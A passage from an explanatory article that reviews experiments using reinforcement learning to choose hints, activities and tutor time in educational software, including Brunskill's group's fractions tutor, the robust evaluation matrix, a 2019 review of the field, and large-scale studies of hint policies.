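It took six versions to get this far. In the first, ELI kept returning to the same group of states. In the second, it began well but later picked states that few students reached. The cause was the opposite of ELI-MBIE's problem. Most possible outcomes brought no reward, so the supposedly optimistic estimates were close to zero and unfamiliar states seemed to have plenty of room for improvement. After Mandel fixed this, the new hints reached many students but made little visible difference. Hints that highlighted part of the screen seemed slightly harmful, perhaps because they helped with one problem without teaching anything that lasted. In later versions, students had to answer a question correctly before going on, and the more experienced writers joined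 for the final one.

By the time of the dissertation, the final version had added 15 hints to each condition. Expert hints made up 34% of all the hints students saw in the ELI condition and only 4% in the random one, so ELI clearly directed the writers to places where students needed help. It is much less certain that the hints helped. The reward penalized students who quit before mastering a section, and the ELI group had 29% less negative reward than the control group. But the random group also looked better than the control group, even though 96% of the hints its students saw were the same. That difference is probably noise, and the ELI result could be partly noise too. Mandel called the results "not fully conclusive" and planned to collect more data.

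The trial also exposed problems that the simulations could not. The program rated new hints optimistically, so it quickly started using them everywhere, and a student who pressed the button again could get the same hint repeatedly. The writers got almost no information about how their earlier hints had performed, and several asked for more training, which Mandel doubted anyone was qualified to give.

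### What the program should measure

A program may also teach badly because it can't tell two kinds of student apart. *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Keramati and Brunskill, 2019) presents a method for finding where a new measurement would help. The method takes an observation such as "solved problem 1", splits the past records with that observation into two hypothetical groups, and estimates how much better a policy could do if it treated the groups differently. If the policy would change and improve enough, the program proposes the split to the designer, who might add a webcam to detect frustration. The policy starts with a few features and gains others only when they affect decisions. The Refraction team instead started with 4,500 features and compressed them.

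In a small maze, the method found the one distinction the best policy needed and learned faster than an earlier algorithm. But the designer was again simulated, and this one knew the true states. A real designer would learn only that some students who solved problem 1 need different treatment, and would have to guess that frustration was the reason.

### Sharing out tutors' time

Schools face a similar choice when a few human tutors help a class that is practising with tutoring software. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (Thomas, Gurung and colleagues, 2023), which Brunskill co-authored, compared this combination with software alone in three studies and found signs that it helped lower-achieving students most. She also co-authored the follow-up, *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested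 a rule for dividing the tutors' attention.

The study followed 635 students in grades 5 to 8 at one US middle school. In the fall they practised maths with a commercial program, IXL, and had no tutors. In the spring, university students joined by video as tutors twice a week. Students who scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test got *proactive* tutoring, in which one tutor checked in on about four students for around 7.5 minutes each. The rest got *reactive* tutoring, in which one tutor served about ten students and helped when asked.

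The main outcome was growth on a standardized test, MAP, divided by the national norm for the grade and season, so that 1 means typical growth. The team relied mainly on the 287 students whose earlier scores were close to the median, because those just above and just below it should be similar. Their fitted models imply these averages:

| Group | Near the median, fall | Near the median, spring | All students, fall | All students, spring |
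|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 1.19 | 2.18 | 1.13 | 1.79 |
| Reactive | 1.46 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.54 |

Among students near the median, growth rose by 0.61 overall (p = 0.003), practice time by 25%, and the number of skills students became proficient in by 36%. Across all students, growth rose by only 0.26, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

Gurung and colleagues conclude that the policy benefits both groups, but the test scores support this mainly for the proactive group. The reactive group's growth near the median did not rise significantly, and among all students it fell slightly. In the practice data for all students, however, the reactive group gained more new skills than the proactive group.

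The evidence for dividing students at the median is thin. The team found no significant difference between the two kinds of tutoring right at the median (p = 0.579), which they take as a sign that it was a suitable dividing line. With so few students near the line, the test could easily have missed a real difference. They also suggest that proactive tutoring helped more the further a student was below the median, but that trend was not significant either (p = 0.247).

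The study had no random assignment and no comparable group without tutors in the spring, so other changes at the school that term could have contributed. The results also varied a lot by grade. Fifth graders' average score rose 13 points between the winter and spring tests and sixth graders' rose 3, compared with a norm of 4 for both. The team had no recordings of the video sessions, so they could not check which parts of the tutoring helped.

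The study used no reinforcement learning to assign tutors. One old test score fixed each student's group for the whole spring, regardless of how the student was doing or whether the tutoring was working. ELI, by contrast, moves writers elsewhere when their additions stop helping. The team suggests adjusting the groups as students progress and running a randomized trial comparing the whole policy with ordinary teaching. That trial could show whether the tutors help, but it would also need a group in which tutors divide their time equally to show whether the lower half should get most of it.

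## A fractions tutor that showed no benefit, and the lessons drawn from it

Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Brunskill tested policies on a harder problem than the one in Refraction. In a fractions tutor for fourth and fifth graders, each policy chose among 155 activities, and the researchers judged it by students' scores on a test afterwards. Neither of their two experiments found a significant difference between policies. The first led them to a new way of checking a policy before students use it, and the two together prompted them to review the whole field in 2019.

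### Choosing among 155 activities

The tutor was a web program that covered making and naming fractions, equivalence and comparison, and addition. Some activities were problems and others were videos followed by questions. The team designed the activities to support three kinds of learning: making sense of an idea, refining a skill through practice (which they call induction and refinement), and becoming fluent. The theory behind this division gives little guidance on when students need each kind, and the team hoped to learn this from the data.

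They first collected records from over 1,000 students, who used the tutor for several sessions between a pretest and an identical posttest. The first 26 activities followed a map of prerequisites, and the tutor chose at random when the map allowed several. After that, it drew activities at random from a pool of 130. A purely random order from the start would have given the most useful data, but it could have put fraction addition before the basics.

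Importance sampling, which had worked for Refraction's six choices, would not work here. Once a student reached the random pool, the chance that their next two activities matched a given policy's choices was 1 in 130 × 129, or about 1 in 17,000. The team therefore had to fit a learner model to the records and test policies on simulated students. For the first experiment, they used a model that inferred from the data how the skills depended on one another.

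They then compared five policies in an experiment with over 300 students. The simulation had overestimated how well the adaptive policy would perform, and posttest scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

### How a simulation flatters its own policy

Suppose each of ten activities teaches a skill to 30% of students. Estimates from a limited set of records will vary by chance, perhaps from 20% to 40%. A planner will choose the activity with the 40% estimate. If the model fitted to those records is then used to simulate students, 40% of them will learn the skill, and the policy will look a third better than it is.

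More records would reduce that error, but they would not correct a model that leaves something out, as in Mandel's counterexample. For instance, simulated students who cannot forget will do very well under a policy that teaches each skill once, but real students may not.

The simulation also gave every student 40 problems. In the classroom, students assigned to one baseline policy completed about 48 on average, while the other groups averaged 28 or fewer. That baseline used only induction and refinement problems, which tended to be the quickest to complete. The extra practice may have made up for the lack of variety.

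Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017) proposed a check on such predictions in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*. The robust evaluation matrix (REM) is a table of each candidate policy's simulated scores under several learner models. In the invented scores below, policy A comes from planning with Bayesian knowledge tracing, and policy B is a simpler adaptive rule.

| Learner model used as the student | Expert order | Policy A | Policy B |
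|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 8.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Statistical model based on counts of right and wrong answers | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Neural network | 7.9 | 7.6 | 8.5 |

A researcher who looked only at the top row would choose policy A and expect a gain of three points. The other rows suggest that most of this gain depends on knowledge tracing being right. Policy B has a smaller predicted gain, but it beats the expert order under all three models, so it is the safer choice. It could still fail if all three models are wrong in the same way.

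The team illustrated REM with two case studies, one from the fractions tutor and one from an earlier concept-learning task. The obvious next step was to use REM to choose a policy and test it on new students.

### The policy that REM chose

For the second experiment, the team kept the baseline that had given students the most practice. This baseline cycled through the three topics, giving twelve randomly chosen induction and refinement problems on each. They also stopped assuming that everyone would do 40 problems. Their simulations now drew the time for each problem from earlier students' records.

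Since time seemed to matter, they tried giving the quickest problems first. In REM, this order did better under many learner models but not all. They then made it adaptive by skipping any problem whose skills the student had probably mastered, using a threshold of 90%. The predicted results improved considerably. The new policy's expected advantage over the baseline ranged from 0.31 to 2.23 points on a 16-point posttest across the models, and was at least one point under most of them.

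The team tested the two policies with 220 students:

| | Baseline | New adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean posttest score | 8.12 | 7.97 |
| Mean gain from pretest | 1.32 | 1.55 |

Both differences were less favourable to the new policy than even the most pessimistic model had predicted, and the difference in gains was not significant. An experiment of this size could easily miss an advantage near the bottom of the predicted range, but an advantage of two points looks unlikely.

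Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill identified two probable causes. One was that the new students were quite different from those in the earlier records. The team had tried to allow for this by fitting models to subgroups of earlier students, and those models still predicted that the new policy would do better. But after the experiment, they did a more extensive analysis and found a school district whose students were predicted to benefit much less.

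The order of the problems may have mattered more. Earlier students had often done many other problems before reaching the "quick" ones, which may be why they finished them quickly. When the new policy put these problems at the start, students took much longer over them. Every model in the matrix drew times from the old records regardless of when in the course a student had met the problem, so comparing the models could not reveal the error. The team suggests building better models of time, or policies that adjust to how long each student is taking.

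### Where reinforcement learning had worked

To find out whether their results were unusual, the three researchers looked for every controlled experiment that had compared a teaching policy derived from data with some other policy on real students. By following citations up to December 2018, they found 34 papers. In 21 studies, an RL policy significantly beat every baseline. Four more found a benefit only for weaker students, four had mixed results, ten found no significant difference, and in one a baseline won. (These add up to 40 studies, though the published text gives the total as 41 in one place and 36 in another. On any of these totals, slightly more than half were clear successes.)

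The success rate depended heavily on what the policy was choosing:

| What the policy chose | Results |
|---|---|
| Flashcard-type items, such as foreign words | Beat every baseline in 11 of 14 studies |
| Examples that teach a concept, as in the Number Game | Most studies beat at least some baselines |
| Types of activity, such as a worked example or a problem to solve | Beat every baseline in 4 of 10 studies, and helped only weaker students in 4 more |
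| Topics that build on one another, as in the fractions tutor | No study beat every baseline |
| Activities chosen for a goal other than learning, as in Refraction | Both studies achieved their goal |

Flashcards are an unusually favorable case for RL. Learning the Spanish for "chair" has little effect on learning the Spanish for "table", so a model can treat each word separately. Psychologists know a lot about how people forget, and they know that spacing out reviews helps. Two of the three studies in which RL didn't succeed used a simple model that ignored forgetting. In the third, the winning "baseline" was an adaptive policy based on a sophisticated psychological model. The only reason it didn't count as RL was that nobody had fitted it to data.

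With fractions, what a student can learn next may depend on everything that came before, and there is no general theory of how to order the topics. Students in these studies were mostly learning basic maths that they were also being taught in class, so a policy could make less difference. Of the 15 studies in classrooms, only three found a significant advantage for an RL policy, and four found a benefit for weaker students.

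Some of the successes also came against weak baselines. Of the 24 studies with a significant benefit, including those that helped only weaker students, 17 (71%) compared RL only with random orders or other RL policies with no record of working well, as did six (35%) of the 17 studies without a significant benefit. By these counts, RL helped in 74% of the studies with only weak baselines and in 39% of those with a stronger one.

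### The review's advice

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill recommend using psychological theory to narrow the problem before applying RL. For instance, novices tend to benefit more from worked examples, and more expert students from solving problems themselves. A policy could therefore start with worked examples and use data only to decide when each student should switch, instead of searching every possible sequence.

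They also recommend comparing new policies with the best existing methods and checking them under several models before deployment. The evidence for such checks is mixed. Several successful studies, including Refraction and the alphabet experiments, used some kind of robust evaluation, while several unsuccessful ones relied on a single model. But the team's own policy failed after passing a check with REM.

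Another suggestion is to share decisions with students and teachers. In a 1972 experiment on German vocabulary, Richard Atkinson found that, compared with a random order, students did 53% better when they chose their own words and 108% better when an RL policy chose them. A mixture of the two might do better than either. In a later study of an equation tutor, Long and Aleven found that students could learn more by choosing problems themselves, with feedback on their choices, than by leaving the choice to the program. A program could also call the teacher when a student keeps practising a skill without mastering it, which would be more responsive than the fixed groups that Gurung and colleagues tested.

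All this advice comes from comparing studies that differed in many ways. The flashcard studies had good theories, but they also had independent items and mostly unfamiliar material. No experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so the review cannot show which of them mattered. Unsuccessful experiments may also be missing from the count. The team had been unsure how useful their own null results would be to other researchers, and they first published the second fractions experiment as an appendix to the review.

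The literature has grown since then, and a systematic review in 2025 covered 89 papers.

### A maths tutor with four kinds of reply

Brunskill's group followed some of this advice in a later project. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2024) taught children in grades 3 to 5 about volume through an online story. When a child typed a message, a policy chose among just four kinds of reply: a direct hint, a guiding question, encouragement or a smiley. The reward was mainly the number of test questions a child got wrong before the lesson and right afterwards, with a large penalty for quitting.

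In the first study, the policy kept learning as children used it. The team then distilled the changing policy into a fixed one and tested it on a small group of new children from more varied backgrounds. The control groups did the same maths without the story or the guide.

| | Children (RL, control) | Mean gain out of 8, RL | Mean gain out of 8, control | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, policy still learning | 258, 68 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
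| Study 2, fixed policy | 17, 18 | 0.70 | −0.22 | 0.28 |

The title refers to children who scored 0 to 2 on the pretest. With the RL tutor, they gained about two points in both studies, more than similar children in the control groups. But this difference was significant only in the second study, which had seven such children in the RL group, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The claim that the tutor helps weaker students most is therefore a promising but unconfirmed hypothesis.

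Even a clear benefit would not have shown that the policy chose its replies well, because the RL group also had a story and a guide to talk to. Ruan and colleagues defend the control by citing an earlier study, in which children did about as well with a similar plain version as with a story, and slightly better than with a story and step-by-step hints. This makes the story an unlikely explanation for a benefit, but it doesn't separate the policy's effect from the guide's. That would require a group whose guide picked its replies at random.

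### One million students and the same hint for everyone

A much larger project suggests that finding good help may matter more than matching it to the student. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) studied six online science courses from CK-12, a non-profit publisher. When a student answered a question wrongly, the program could offer help, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or definitions of key words, before a second attempt. For several months it chose the help at random, which gave the team enough data to evaluate 43,355 pieces of help across 10,210 questions.

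They then built a policy that gave every student the action with the best average result for that question, and compared it with random help in over 166,000 live practice sessions. In biology, success on the second attempt rose from 58.5% to 68.3%, and the share of sessions that reached the target of ten correct answers rose from 67.6% to 71.2%. Across the six courses, the share of completed sessions rose by 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points.

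Random help is a weak baseline, a problem raised in the 2019 review. Schmucker and colleagues also made an offline comparison, on biology questions, between the learned policy and a simple rule of always showing a paragraph from the lesson. The learned policy did better on second attempts, with 67.3% correct against 61.5%, but the rate of completed sessions was only slightly higher, at 84.0% against 83.7%.

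The team next asked whether some students would benefit from different help. They had data on features such as estimated ability, response times and past use of the program. For 7,458 actions, they estimated whether switching some students away from the action that was best on average would improve results. They found a significant benefit for three actions when the outcome was second attempts, for one when it was estimated ability, and for none when it was completed sessions.

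Personalising helps only when the best choice differs from one student to another. A hint might raise strong students' success by 20 points and weak students' by 10, and still be the best available choice for both.

This is strong evidence against large gains from personalised hints in these courses, but it doesn't rule out small ones. Even when comparing whole actions, the team could detect differences in students' overall performance for only about 11% of questions, so they could easily have missed subtler differences between groups of students. Most of the questions tested recall, and the policy made one decision at a time instead of planning a sequence. Schmucker and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis of 270 children using the story-based maths tutor, in which Nie, Reuel and Brunskill estimated that a policy using the children's characteristics had similar effects to one that ignored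 them.

### A stronger baseline in Taipei

The Taipei trial by Chung and colleagues is a better test of the review's advice, because its baseline was a sensible order of problems. Much of the material was also new to many of the students. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations from adaptive practice, while those with some Python experience gained almost nothing (0.008). That fits the review's suggestion that RL can help more when students are learning something for the first time.

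The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, the adaptive group practised for about an hour per module and the control group for half an hour or less. Chung and colleagues estimate that greater engagement explains nearly all of the gain, though they caution that this analysis does not prove cause and effect. The students had volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications, so less motivated students might not put in the extra time.

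The policy adjusted difficulty only within each module, and everyone took the ten modules in the same order. It therefore did not choose which topic came next, the problem the fractions tutor had left unsolved.
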